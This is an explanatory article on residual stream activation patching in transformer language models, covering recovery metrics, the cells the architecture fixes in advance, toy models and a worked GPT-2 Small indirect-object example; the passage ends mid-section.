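# Residual stream patching by layer and token position

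## The residual stream and how one cell of it is patched

Residual stream patching is a technique for locating the information a language model uses to make a prediction. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can understand. An experimenter runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, copies the model's internal state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and measures how much the prediction changes. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a heatmap. A strong effect at one point means that the model's state there contains information that distinguishes the two prompts, and that the rest of the computation uses it.

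The heatmap does not show which part of the network computed that information, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the same residual stream.

### A transformer as a grid

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part combines information from different token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network, processes each position separately.

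Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, so every token position has a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no computing of its own, and anything a layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the update as an equation, here in slightly simpler notation:

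$$h(l,i) = h(l-1,i) + a(l,i) + m(l,i)$$

Here h(l, i) is the stream at position i after layer l, a(l, i) is the attention output and m(l, i) is the MLP output. The sum starts from h(0, i), the token's embedding plus a vector that encodes its position. For an input of T tokens, a model with L layers computes its prediction from h(L, T) alone. A linear map turns that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

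The MLP output at position i depends only on the stream at position i. The attention output there depends on the streams at positions 1 to i, because a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model has to predict "Paris" at the last token, and information about the tower can reach that token only through an attention layer.

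An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head gives a weight to every position up to i, puts the streams at those positions through a learned linear map, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at i. The weights come from comparing the stream at i with the streams at the other positions. So a change to the stream at one position can have two effects further on: it alters the content that later positions receive, and it alters how strongly they attend to that position in the first place. (Modern models also normalise the vector before each part takes it as input, but the normalised copy does not go back into the stream.)

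The values h(l, i) form a grid indexed by layer and position, and each entry is a cell. A 12-layer model and a 15-token prompt give 180 cells. Published heatmaps lay out this grid differently. Meng and colleagues list the tokens down the side and run the layers from left to right, while Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, runs the layers down the side with the earliest at the top.

### Overwriting one cell

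The example here is a pair of prompts from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which uses them to introduce the general method.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one detail and have the same number of tokens, so that position i means the same thing in both. "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer "Paris") is the clean prompt, and "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome") is the corrupted one. Whether two names have equal length depends on the model's tokeniser, so this needs checking.
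2. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache every cell, that is, store all the values h(l, i).
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its logits as a baseline.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation arrives at the chosen layer and position, replace the corrupted vector with the clean one from the cache.
5. Let the rest of the run proceed normally. Later layers at that position, and later positions whose attention draws on it, compute their values from the replacement.
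6. Record the recovery, a score for how much of the clean behaviour has come back.
7. Undo the replacement, move to the next cell, and repeat from step 4 until every cell has a score.

The source position is the token where the prompts differ, though a name such as "Eiffel Tower" may span several tokens. The final position is the last token, from which the model predicts the answer.

If the patched run shifts towards "Paris", the copied vector was sufficient to produce that answer in the context of the Colosseum prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that explains interpretability methods to non-experts, concludes that if the output stays the same, the information was somewhere else. That inference is less certain, because a cell may hold part of the information the model needs but too little to change the output alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*,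 call the clean-to-corrupted copy denoising. The reverse copy, which they call noising, tests whether the clean vector is necessary.

Some experiments cannot meet the equal-length condition. The prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) vary in their time horizons and reward amounts, which take different numbers of tokens to write. The study matches positions by the fixed headings in its prompt template, such as SITUATION, TASK and OBJECTIVE, and interpolates linearly between them. This works because the template is rigid, whereas free text would have few fixed points to match.

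A patch replaces the entire vector. Writing Δ for "clean value minus corrupted value" and unrolling the update equation down to the embeddings shows what the replacement brings with it:

$$\Delta h(l,i) = \Delta h(0,i) + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left[ \Delta a(k,i) + \Delta m(k,i) \right]$$

One patch restores the sum of the differences in the embedding and in every attention and MLP output at that position up to layer l. A large effect therefore shows that the decisive information is present at position i by layer l and that something later uses it, but it doesn't show which term supplied it. At layer 10, for example, the result would look the same whether the information came from the MLP in layer 3, an attention head in layer 9, or the token's own embedding.

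### Scoring the result

The score needs a measure of which answer the model favours. The usual choice is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, since softmax shifts both logits by the same amount before they become log-probabilities. Recovery places the patched run on a scale between the two baselines:

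$$\text{recovery}(l,i) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one cell raises this difference to 2.5, recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. The patched model gives "Paris" the higher logit once the difference passes zero, which happens here at a recovery of one third. This threshold depends on the baselines and is not generally 0.5.

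Zhang and Nanda note that the score typically lies between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't limit it to that range. A patch scores above 1 if it overshoots the clean run, and below 0 if it pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports large negative values for some early-layer cells in GPT-2 Small.

Meng and colleagues measure effects as differences in the probability of the right answer and do not normalise them. Their total effect is the probability in the clean run minus the probability in the corrupted run, and a cell's indirect effect is the probability in the patched run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Recovery is an indirect effect divided by a total effect, with logit differences in place of probabilities.

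### What a full sweep costs

Each cell needs its own forward pass, one complete run of the model from prompt to prediction. The clean and corrupted runs add two more to the total. *From Correlation to Cause* patches all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small at every position in a 15-token prompt, which takes 180 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a 100-token prompt would take 4,800 patched runs, and averaging over many pairs would multiply that by the number of pairs.

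That is still far fewer runs than finer-grained patching needs. GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads in each layer, so patching every head at every position of the same 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as residual stream cells, and then moving to finer ones, since the coarse results narrow down where finer patches are needed.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates the effect of every patch at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the clean-minus-corrupted difference in an activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, which treats the model as linear near the corrupted run. Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as a residual stream. The approximation relies on the patch being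 a small change, and replacing a whole cell is often a large one. Running the model once per cell is therefore safer for maps of the residual stream.

### Three places to read the stream

A layer contains more than one place to read or overwrite the stream, so two heatmaps of the same experiment can be offset by one row. The labels below come from TransformerLens, an open-source library for such experiments, and many papers use them.

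| Label | Place in layer l | Value at position i |
|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | before attention | h(l−1, i) |
| resid_mid | between attention and MLP | h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) |
| resid_post | after the MLP | h(l, i) |

The output of one layer is the input of the next, as the notation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes explicit. So resid_post (the stream leaving a layer) at layer 7 is the same vector as resid_pre (the stream entering a layer) at layer 8. Nanda and *From Correlation to Cause* patch resid_pre, while *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model carries out a comparison task, patches resid_post. An effect that ends at layer 7 on a resid_post map will end at layer 8 on a resid_pre map. A model with L layers has L + 1 states at the boundaries between layers, counting the embeddings, so a sweep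 with L rows omits one. A resid_pre sweep omits the final state, from which the logits are computed, and a resid_post sweep omits the raw embeddings.

Layer numbering is another source of off-by-one errors. The equations above count layers from 1, while software usually counts from 0. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" as the older label for what the library's newer interface calls "blocks.5.hook_out". Both refer to the output of the sixth layer, written h(6, i) here.

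An error of one row matters because researchers use the map to decide which layer's attention to examine next. Patching resid_mid can help identify the right layer. Suppose that patching resid_pre at position i in layer l restores the right answer, but patching resid_mid at the same position and layer does not. Only layer l's attention lies between the two points, and by the time the resid_mid patch takes effect, later positions have already read the corrupted vector. Attention in layer l therefore moved the information from position i to later positions. This test needs a model that runs attention before the MLP. Some architectures run the two in parallel on the same input. Meng and colleagues point out that their method also works on those, but such a layer has no midpoint at which the MLP's input already includes the attention output.

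### Origin and names

The method goes back to two papers from April 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a technique from causal inference that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They illustrate this with a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which affects their health. They treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as the intermediate variables. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they kept the text unchanged, set a neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured the change in the relative probabilities of "he" and "she".

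Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, swapped whole vectors, which is closer to patching a cell. They studied BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, on the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. They considered 36 locations, 12 rows of vectors at each of three tokens. Classifiers trained on those vectors could recover the relation between the two key words at 34 of the 36, so decoding alone gave little idea of where BERT used it. They then picked the most promising location and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. On four subsets of the data, the largest with 98 examples, the outputs changed exactly as a simple hand-written algorithm predicted. Two years later, Meng and colleagues applied the idea to factual recall in GPT models,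 restoring one hidden state at a time across all layers and tokens. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, whereas later work mostly uses a second prompt.

Because of these mixed origins, the technique has several names. "Activation patching" is the broadest, since the activation can be a single neuron as well as a cell of the residual stream. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating it as a synonym of "interchange intervention", the term from Geiger and colleagues, though it notes that some authors also use "activation patching" for ablation (removing an activation's normal value, such as by setting it to zero) and other transformations. "Causal tracing" is the least reliable name, because some authors use it for the noise-based procedure of Meng and colleagues and others for any copy from clean to corrupted, the sense that the post *how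 to think about activation patching* prefers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the term.

Terminology still varies. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) calls its layer-by-token sweep a causal trace, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment as residual stream interchange interventions. The names of the prompts vary too. Heimersheim and Nanda and *PatchLens* both call the run that supplies the vector the "source", but they call the run that receives it the "destination" and the "target", respectively. The literature on interchange interventions calls the receiving run the "base". The source prompt is unrelated to the source position, which is the token where the two prompts differ.

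## What the architecture fixes about the map before any experiment

Many values on a residual stream map follow from the transformer's wiring, whatever the model and task. They are useful for checking that the code works, but they are not findings. In published heatmaps, the effect usually begins at the changed word and ends at the last token, and the wiring guarantees both. An experiment can only show the route between those two positions and the layers involved.

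The derivations below assume a denoising sweep over two prompts of T tokens. The prompts differ only at the source position s, which comes before the final position T, and the model produces a different logit difference on each. The full map has L + 1 rows, from the embeddings h(0, i) to the output of the last layer, h(L, i).

### The edges of the map

Before the source position, the two prompts have the same tokens, so h(0, i) is the same in both runs. Attention at position i reads only from positions 1 to i, so h(1, i) is also the same, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Patching one of these cells replaces a vector with an identical copy, so recovery is exactly 0 in every row.

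In the input row, the positions after the source also hold the same embeddings in both runs, because no attention layer has run yet. Only h(0, s) differs. Replacing it with its clean value turns the corrupted input into the clean one, so the rest of the run is identical to the clean run and recovery is exactly 1.

In the output row, the model computes its logits from h(L, T) alone. Copying the clean vector into that cell gives the clean logits and a recovery of 1. No later computation uses the other cells in the row, so patching them gives 0. As formulas:

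$$\text{recovery}(l,i) = 0 \quad \text{for all } i < s$$

$$\text{recovery}(0,s) = 1, \qquad \text{recovery}(0,i) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq s$$

$$\text{recovery}(L,T) = 1, \qquad \text{recovery}(L,i) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq T$$

For GPT-2 Small and a 15-token prompt, the full map has 13 × 15 = 195 cells. If the prompts differ at the tenth token, these rules fix 129 of them. The other 66, in rows 1 to 11 at positions 10 to 15, depend on the model. Nanda therefore calls both ends of the map obvious and looks in the middle for evidence of whether the effect passes through other tokens and how abruptly it shifts.

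*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, reports the usual pattern in a 10-layer model. At layer 0, patching corrupted positions has about 20 times the effect of patching clean ones. By the late layers, nearly all of the effect comes from patching the prediction position. The architecture determines the direction of this shift but not the layers in which it happens.

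The values that the architecture fixes can be used to check a patching setup. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patches the position from which a model with state-space and convolution layers gives its answer. Recovery after the last layer is 1.000, which the paper treats as a sanity check. One layer earlier, it is 97.5% on Parity (is the number of ones odd or even?) and 98.4% on Dyck-2 (matching two kinds of brackets). These two results are informative because the remaining block still takes in corrupted states from every other position. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) scores its patches at the last layer with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Patching there should give about 1 whatever the content, and the measured average is 1.01. A value far from 1 in such a check usually means a bug, such as a patch in the wrong row or a misaligned position.

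One of the guarantees is weaker when the two prompts differ in several tokens, because only patching all the differing cells in the input row together is certain to give 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with two versions of a movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching only one of these words has roughly half the effect of patching the whole layer, because the other word still comes from the corrupted review.

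### Patching a whole layer

Patching every position in one row always gives a recovery of 1. The rest of the computation after row l is a function of the T vectors in that row:

$$LD = F_l\big(h(l,1),\, h(l,2),\, \ldots,\, h(l,T)\big)$$

F_l contains only the model's weights and the positions of the tokens, which are the same in both runs. Replacing all T vectors with their clean values therefore produces the clean logit difference exactly. This holds for every row from 0 to L, so a plot of whole-layer patches is a flat line at 1, whether the model recalls the city in layer 2 or layer 40.

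Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this result and call such a set of cells a complete cut, since every path from the input to the output passes through it. The final position after the last layer is a complete cut of one cell. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses the same property to choose where to look for a "world model" in a network. It adds that the vectors must be taken after the residual addition, because otherwise the incoming stream bypasses the cut.

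To locate something, a study therefore has to patch only part of a row. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream at only one position, on the grounds that patching all positions is uninformative. However, one of its experiments patches attention and MLP outputs at all 34 token positions at once. This can still distinguish between layers, because it replaces only what one layer adds to the corrupted stream, not the stream itself.

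The proof requires that the two prompts have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding, and that each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Some models that process images break the last condition. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) patches Qwen3-VL, which reads video frames, to see what restores its behaviour after the frames are shuffled. Qwen3-VL adds image features to the stream again inside each of its first three layers. Patching clean vectors into the input of the first layer therefore does not keep the shuffled features out, and the study includes a condition that patches all three layers.

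Patching large groups of tokens gives scores close to the guaranteed value for the same reason. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swaps the names in a prompt and measures how far patches restore the model's preference for the correct description. Restoring the names, the descriptions and a set of marker tokens together gives a score of at least 0.86 at every layer. A high score from such a large patch is weak evidence about any one of the three groups. Patching the groups separately is more informative, and the description tokens alone restore almost nothing at any layer.

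### A toy model with three layers

A small example shows what happens between the edges. The model has three layers and three positions: A is the source, B is a filler word, and C is the final position. The token at A is "Eiffel Tower" in the clean prompt and "Colosseum" in the corrupted one. We treat each name as one token. We write +1 for the clean name or its city, Paris, and −1 for the corrupted name or its city, Rome.

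- In layer 1, the MLP at A turns the name into an attribute, the city, and adds it to the stream at A.
- In layer 2, attention copies half of the attribute from A to C.
- In layer 3, attention copies the other half from A to C.

All other components add zero. The logit difference (LD) is the total that has arrived at C, so it is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the clean run and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 in the corrupted run. Recovery is (LD + 1) / 2.

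Patching A at the input of layer 1 replaces the name, so the MLP computes Paris, both attention layers copy from a clean stream, and recovery is 1. Patching A at the input of layer 2 replaces both the name and the attribute. Both attention layers run after the patch, so recovery is again 1. By the input of layer 3, layer 2 has already copied −0.5 to C. Layer 3 then adds +0.5, so the logit difference is 0 and recovery is 0.5. After layer 3, C has received both halves of the wrong attribute, so patching A changes nothing.

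At C, the stream is the same in both runs until layer 2, so the first two patches give 0. At the input of layer 3, the clean stream at C contains +0.5. Layer 3 then adds −0.5 from the corrupted stream at A, which makes recovery 0.5. At the output, the clean vector contains both halves, and recovery is 1. B never receives anything.

| Position | Input of layer 1 | Input of layer 2 | Input of layer 3 | Output |
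|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B (filler) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (final) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The handoff from A to C takes place in layers 2 and 3.

### Why the effect fades at the source

In the toy model, the stream at A still contains the city after layer 3. Attention adds a copy to the stream at C and subtracts nothing from the stream at A. Recovery at A falls to 0 because no remaining layer can copy the city from there.

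The same holds in any transformer with a causal mask. Suppose the patch replaces h(l−1, s), the source cell at the input of layer l. Layer l computes its output at s from this clean vector and from the positions before it, which are the same in both runs. So h(l, s) comes out clean without a patch of its own, and so does every later cell at the source. A patch at h(l, s) leaves those cells in the same state. The two patches differ in one respect: with the earlier one, later positions take in the clean source vector in layer l's attention, and with the later one they take in the corrupted vector. Hence

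$$\text{recovery}(l-1,s) - \text{recovery}(l,s) = \text{effect of what later positions take from } s \text{ in layer } l$$

Erasing the information at the source cannot cause this drop. If layer l removed the difference between the runs before any later position had used it, the patch at h(l−1, s) would have had no effect. A recovery of 0 at the source means that nothing later layers read from that cell changes the answer, usually because they read nothing relevant, though two contributions could also cancel out.

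*Deneb-Vritra* shows a fade of this kind in a real model. Patching the name tokens restores 0.93 of the correct preference at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, then 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about 0 at layer 24. The sharp fall begins within layers 13 to 16, where the study finds that the marker tokens receive information about the names.

Information can remain readable long after it stops affecting the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layers, linear classifiers can read the count with over 90% accuracy from the vectors at the image patches that contain the objects, but copying those vectors from another image no longer changes the prediction. In the middle layers, copying them does change the prediction, although the classifiers read the count only weakly. These models have no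 causal mask, so the equation above does not apply to them exactly, but the effect fades for a similar reason. The paper suggests that attention has stopped passing the count to the token from which the model predicts.

Models also erase information, but detecting this takes other measurements because a patching map doesn't distinguish a source cell that has lost its information from one that later layers ignore. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, define erasure in three steps: a component adds its output to the stream, later components use it, and another component then reads it and adds its negative. In a four-layer model, they found that the output of one first-layer head remains almost fully present through the second layer, and that six of the eight heads in the third layer together remove about 90.7% of it. When they blocked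 those heads from reading the first head's output, 0.91 of that output was still present after the third layer's attention, compared with 0.12 normally. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) instead used classifiers to look for losses in Llama-2-7b, and their accuracy at identifying the current and previous tokens falls over successive layers.

### Why the values in a row need not add up to 1

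Each row of the toy map adds up to 1, which suggests that recovery divides a fixed quantity among the positions. That is true only if the contributions of the positions simply add. Write R(S) for the recovery after patching a set S of cells in one row. If only two cells in the row differ between the runs, at positions i and j, then patching both is equivalent to patching the whole row, so R({i, j}) = 1. The interaction between them is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects miss:

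$$I(i,j) = R(\{i,j\}) - R(\{i\}) - R(\{j\}) = 1 - R(\{i\}) - R(\{j\})$$

If the model needs both cells, patching either one alone recovers nothing, so the recoveries are 0 and 0 and the interaction is 1. The row then looks blank on the map even though it contains everything the model needs. If each cell holds a full copy and either is enough, the recoveries are 1 and 1 and the interaction is −1. With more than two cells, the separate recoveries add up to 1 minus the sum of the interactions of every pair and every larger group. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two arrangements as AND and OR gates, and which of them a sweep detects depends on the direction of the patch.

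*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves the corresponding formula for patches of model components. It also shows that the interaction between a component and the stream that bypasses it is zero if the rest of the network responds additively to changes in the two. Otherwise, the interaction is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the curvature of the later computation, so clean and corrupted prompts that are close together tend to produce small interactions. In Tracr models, which a compiler builds from written programs, each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and most later operations use the variables separately. The interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 such models.

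In trained models, the effects of separate patches need not add. On a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with one of two names, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in the clean run with corrupted ones. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads of a known circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is corrupted. This experiment patched heads, but residual cells feed into the same attention and MLP layers, so there is no reason to expect their effects to add either.

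Patching some of the positions in a row can restore more of the effect than patching all of them. In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer open model, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and verb positions of their movie reviews together and restored 120.3% of the full effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Patching the whole row restores exactly 100%, so adding the remaining positions must lower the score by about 20 points. This was the only one of seven models in which the two positions exceeded 100%.

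### Why the final position need not rise steadily

Recovery at the final position starts at 0 and ends at 1, but it can fall in between. Unlike a source vector, a clean vector at the final position does not stay clean. Every later attention layer reads from earlier positions, which still carry the corrupted information, and adds the result to the patched stream. Recovery therefore depends on how much clean information had reached the final position by the patched layer and on what the remaining layers add.

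Recovery can exceed 1 if we change the toy model so that layer 2 copies 1.5 times the attribute to C and layer 3 copies −0.5 times the attribute as a correction. The clean and corrupted logit differences are still 1 and −1. Patching C at the input of layer 3 puts +1.5 there. Layer 3 then computes its correction from the corrupted attribute, so it adds +0.5 where the clean run would add −0.5. The logit difference is 2 and recovery is 1.5. At the output, recovery at C is 1 again. Patching A at the input of layer 3 gives a recovery of −0.5, because it restores only the correction. Components that act against the right answer also occur in trained models. In the name task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured two heads whose clean outputs lower the logit difference by 0.8 and 1.6 when patched into the corrupted run.

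Later layers can also undo a patch completely. In *Deneb-Vritra*, restoring the marker tokens before layer 13 has no effect, because the markers take in the corrupted names again in layers 13 to 16. Similarly, in the vision transformers in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, classifiers can read the count from the token used for prediction with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token flips the prediction only in the final layers. The paper suggests that attention may still be adding new signals from the image in between. The information may therefore already be at the final position even when patching there gives a low value.

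Work on information content had found the same difference between a layer and a single position before patching became common. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimated how much information the vector at each position contains about its own input token. In a model trained to fill in masked words, this amount fell from layer to layer, then rose again in the top two. A single position can regain lost information about the input from other positions, but a whole layer cannot, because its only source is the layer before it.

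### Where the information is and which layer computed it

In the toy model, the MLP in layer 1 does all the computation, and the attention layers just copy its result. Yet recovery at A is 1 both before and after layer 1, and it changes in layers 2 and 3, where the copying happens. The equation for the source position shows that this pattern holds beyond this example, because recovery at the source changes only when later positions read from it. An MLP at the source receives a clean input from the earlier patch and produces a clean output, so its computation doesn't change recovery in that column.

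Patching component outputs gives a different result. Copying the clean output of the layer 1 MLP at A into the corrupted run gives a recovery of 1, since both attention layers then copy Paris. Every other MLP patch gives 0. This map shows the layer and position where the model converts the name to a city.

Another version of the toy model does the computation in a different place but has exactly the same residual map. In this version, attention copies the name to C, half in layer 2 and half in layer 3, and the layer 3 MLP at C turns it into the city. If that MLP responds in proportion to its input, an equal mixture of the two names gives a logit difference of 0. Recovery is again 1, 1, 0.5, 0 at A and 0, 0, 0.5, 1 at C. The model now looks up the city two layers later and at another token, but only the MLP patches show this, with the 1 now at layer 3, position C. Nanda makes the same point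 about a real residual map, which tracks where a piece of information is but not what the model computes with it. Extra prompts would not help distinguish these two models on a residual map, because all their cells agree.

A cell holds the running total of everything added at its position, and the attention outputs in that total depend on earlier positions. In a 15-token prompt, h(10, 15) depends on all 150 cells in rows 0 to 9, and patching it copies their combined result. High recovery there means the decisive computation happens somewhere among those cells and the layers that connect them. This sets a latest possible layer for the computation but not an earliest one.

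Component patches reduce this problem but don't remove it. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component's clean output comes from a run in which every earlier layer was also clean, so patching it can restore the behaviour because of work those earlier layers did. In the first toy model, patching the attention output at C gives 0.5 in layer 2 and 0.5 in layer 3, although neither layer computes the city. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the general concern that a module can appear important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier modules. They propose copying weights instead of activations. They move one head's or neuron's weights from a further-trained version of a model into the base model, then measure how much this recovers of an internal state related to following instructions.

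This distinction affects how to interpret published results. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) presents patching as a way to find where a network computes information. It compares sentences about good and bad news with neutral ones in three language models, and records the layer at which a residual patch has the largest effect. That layer is at 14–27% of the model's depth for bad news and 53–66% for good news, and the paper concludes that models process the two at different depths. Its procedure specifies a layer for each patch but no token position. If each patch covers every position, patching at any layer should restore the clean score, apart from rounding and padding effects, so the location of the peak has no meaning. If each patch covers a single position, a word such as "rejected" would produce an early peak simply by being in the prompt, before later tokens have taken any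 information from it. The difference between good and bad news could then be real, but it would reflect when other tokens pick up the information rather than when the model computes it.

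## One pair of prompts worked through: the indirect object sentence in GPT-2 Small

Nanda illustrates residual stream patching with one pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Each patch copies the clean run's residual stream at one layer and token position into the corrupted run. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

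The correct completion is the indirect object, the person who receives the bag. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and traced the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for it. On 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their account is much more detailed than a heatmap and can be used to check one.

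The subject of the sentence is the giver, whose name occurs twice. The two prompts differ only at the name's second occurrence, just before "gave". This second subject token is the source position, and the last "to" is the final position.

### Reading the map region by region

Nanda's TransformerLens notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, contains code for nearly the same experiment, with "shops" in place of "store". Its prompts have 15 tokens, including a start marker. The second subject is the 11th token and the final "to" is the 15th. The notebook patches the stream at the start of each of the 12 layers, which gives 180 cells. It numbers the layers from 0, so row 7 of the map shows the results of patching the stream entering layer 7.

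The architecture fixes 125 of the 180 values. Of these, 120 are at the ten tokens before the second subject, and the other five are in row 0. The remaining 55 values form a block of 11 rows and five tokens: the second subject, "gave", "the", "bag" and "to".

| Region | Recovery | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the second subject, all rows | 0 | Yes |
| Second subject, row 0 | 1 | Yes |
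| Later tokens, row 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Second subject, from row 1 until the handoff | Near 1 | No |
| "gave", "the" and "bag", from row 1 | Near 0 | No |
| Handoff to the final token | At layers 7 and 8 | Only its direction |
| Final token, after the handoff | Near 1 | No |

Nanda's two main findings are that the effect stays concentrated in the second subject's column before shifting fairly sharply to the final token's, and that the columns between them are blank. If the model had copied the subject's identity to "gave" in an early layer and collected it from there later, the column for "gave" would have shown an effect in the rows between. If the model had moved the information a little at a time over most of its depth, the shift would have been spread across many rows.

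The handoff also narrows down which attention layers to examine. Recovery at the source falls only when later positions read from it, so a drop between rows 7 and 8 comes from attention in layer 7, and one between rows 8 and 9 comes from layer 8. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, so the search for the heads that move the information narrows from 144 to 24.

The columns on the left are blank because the prompts are identical there, but the model still uses some of those tokens. It copies its answer from the first "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that a few late heads, which they call Name Mover Heads, attend from the final position to the indirect object and copy its name to the output. The identical tokens also limit the finding that the information passes through no intermediate token. Part of the circuit does use one, the token right after the subject's first occurrence, but it comes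 before the prompts diverge, so patching it has no effect.

### What the map leaves open

The map tracks which name is the second subject but not how the model uses that information. Nanda gives two mechanisms consistent with the map.

Attention heads at the subject's second mention detect that the name has occurred before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 move this information to the final token, where later heads use it to avoid copying the repeated name.

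In the rival mechanism, the heads in layers 7 and 8 are "subject movers", which copy the name "John" to the final token without any information about duplication. Later heads then copy every earlier name except "John", so the model detects the duplicate at the end of the sentence instead of in the middle.

Both mechanisms would produce identical heatmaps, because under either one a clean vector at the second subject restores "Mary" until layer 7, and a clean vector at the final token restores it after layer 8.

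The map also doesn't show when the model does its computation at the second subject. Recovery there stays close to 1 from row 0 until the handoff, but the residual stream vector changes a lot over those rows. In *Intervening in the Residual Stream*, MadHatter (2023) compared these vectors between sentences that name the indirect object first in the opening clause and sentences that name the subject first. From the attention part of layer 5 until that of layer 8, the vectors differed mainly by this order. MadHatter then changed the vectors just enough for a simple classifier to read the opposite order from them. After this change, the model usually preferred the subject's name, and the Name Mover Heads attended mostly to the first subject instead of the indirect object. So by row 7 the cell contains a usable signal about the order of the names, which the row 0 cell can't contain because it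 holds only the embedding of one name. Patching either cell still gives nearly the same recovery.

A high value at the final token is similarly ambiguous, since it does not mean that the answer is already there. The notebook also applied the model's output map directly to the final token's stream after each layer to see which name scored higher. There was no sign of the right answer before layer 7, and almost all of the preference for it came from attention in layer 9. A clean vector at the start of layer 9 therefore restores the behaviour mainly by steering the next layers to the right name.

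Some parts of the task don't appear on the map. The model has to recognise that a name should come next, that the word needs a leading space, and that John and Mary are names. Both prompts require all of this equally, so no patch can affect it. Nanda points out that this is intentional, because the pair isolates one decision and holds the others constant.

### From two layers to four heads

To find what moves the information, the notebook patches the output of one attention head at a time. In layers 7 and 8, the heads that matter are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

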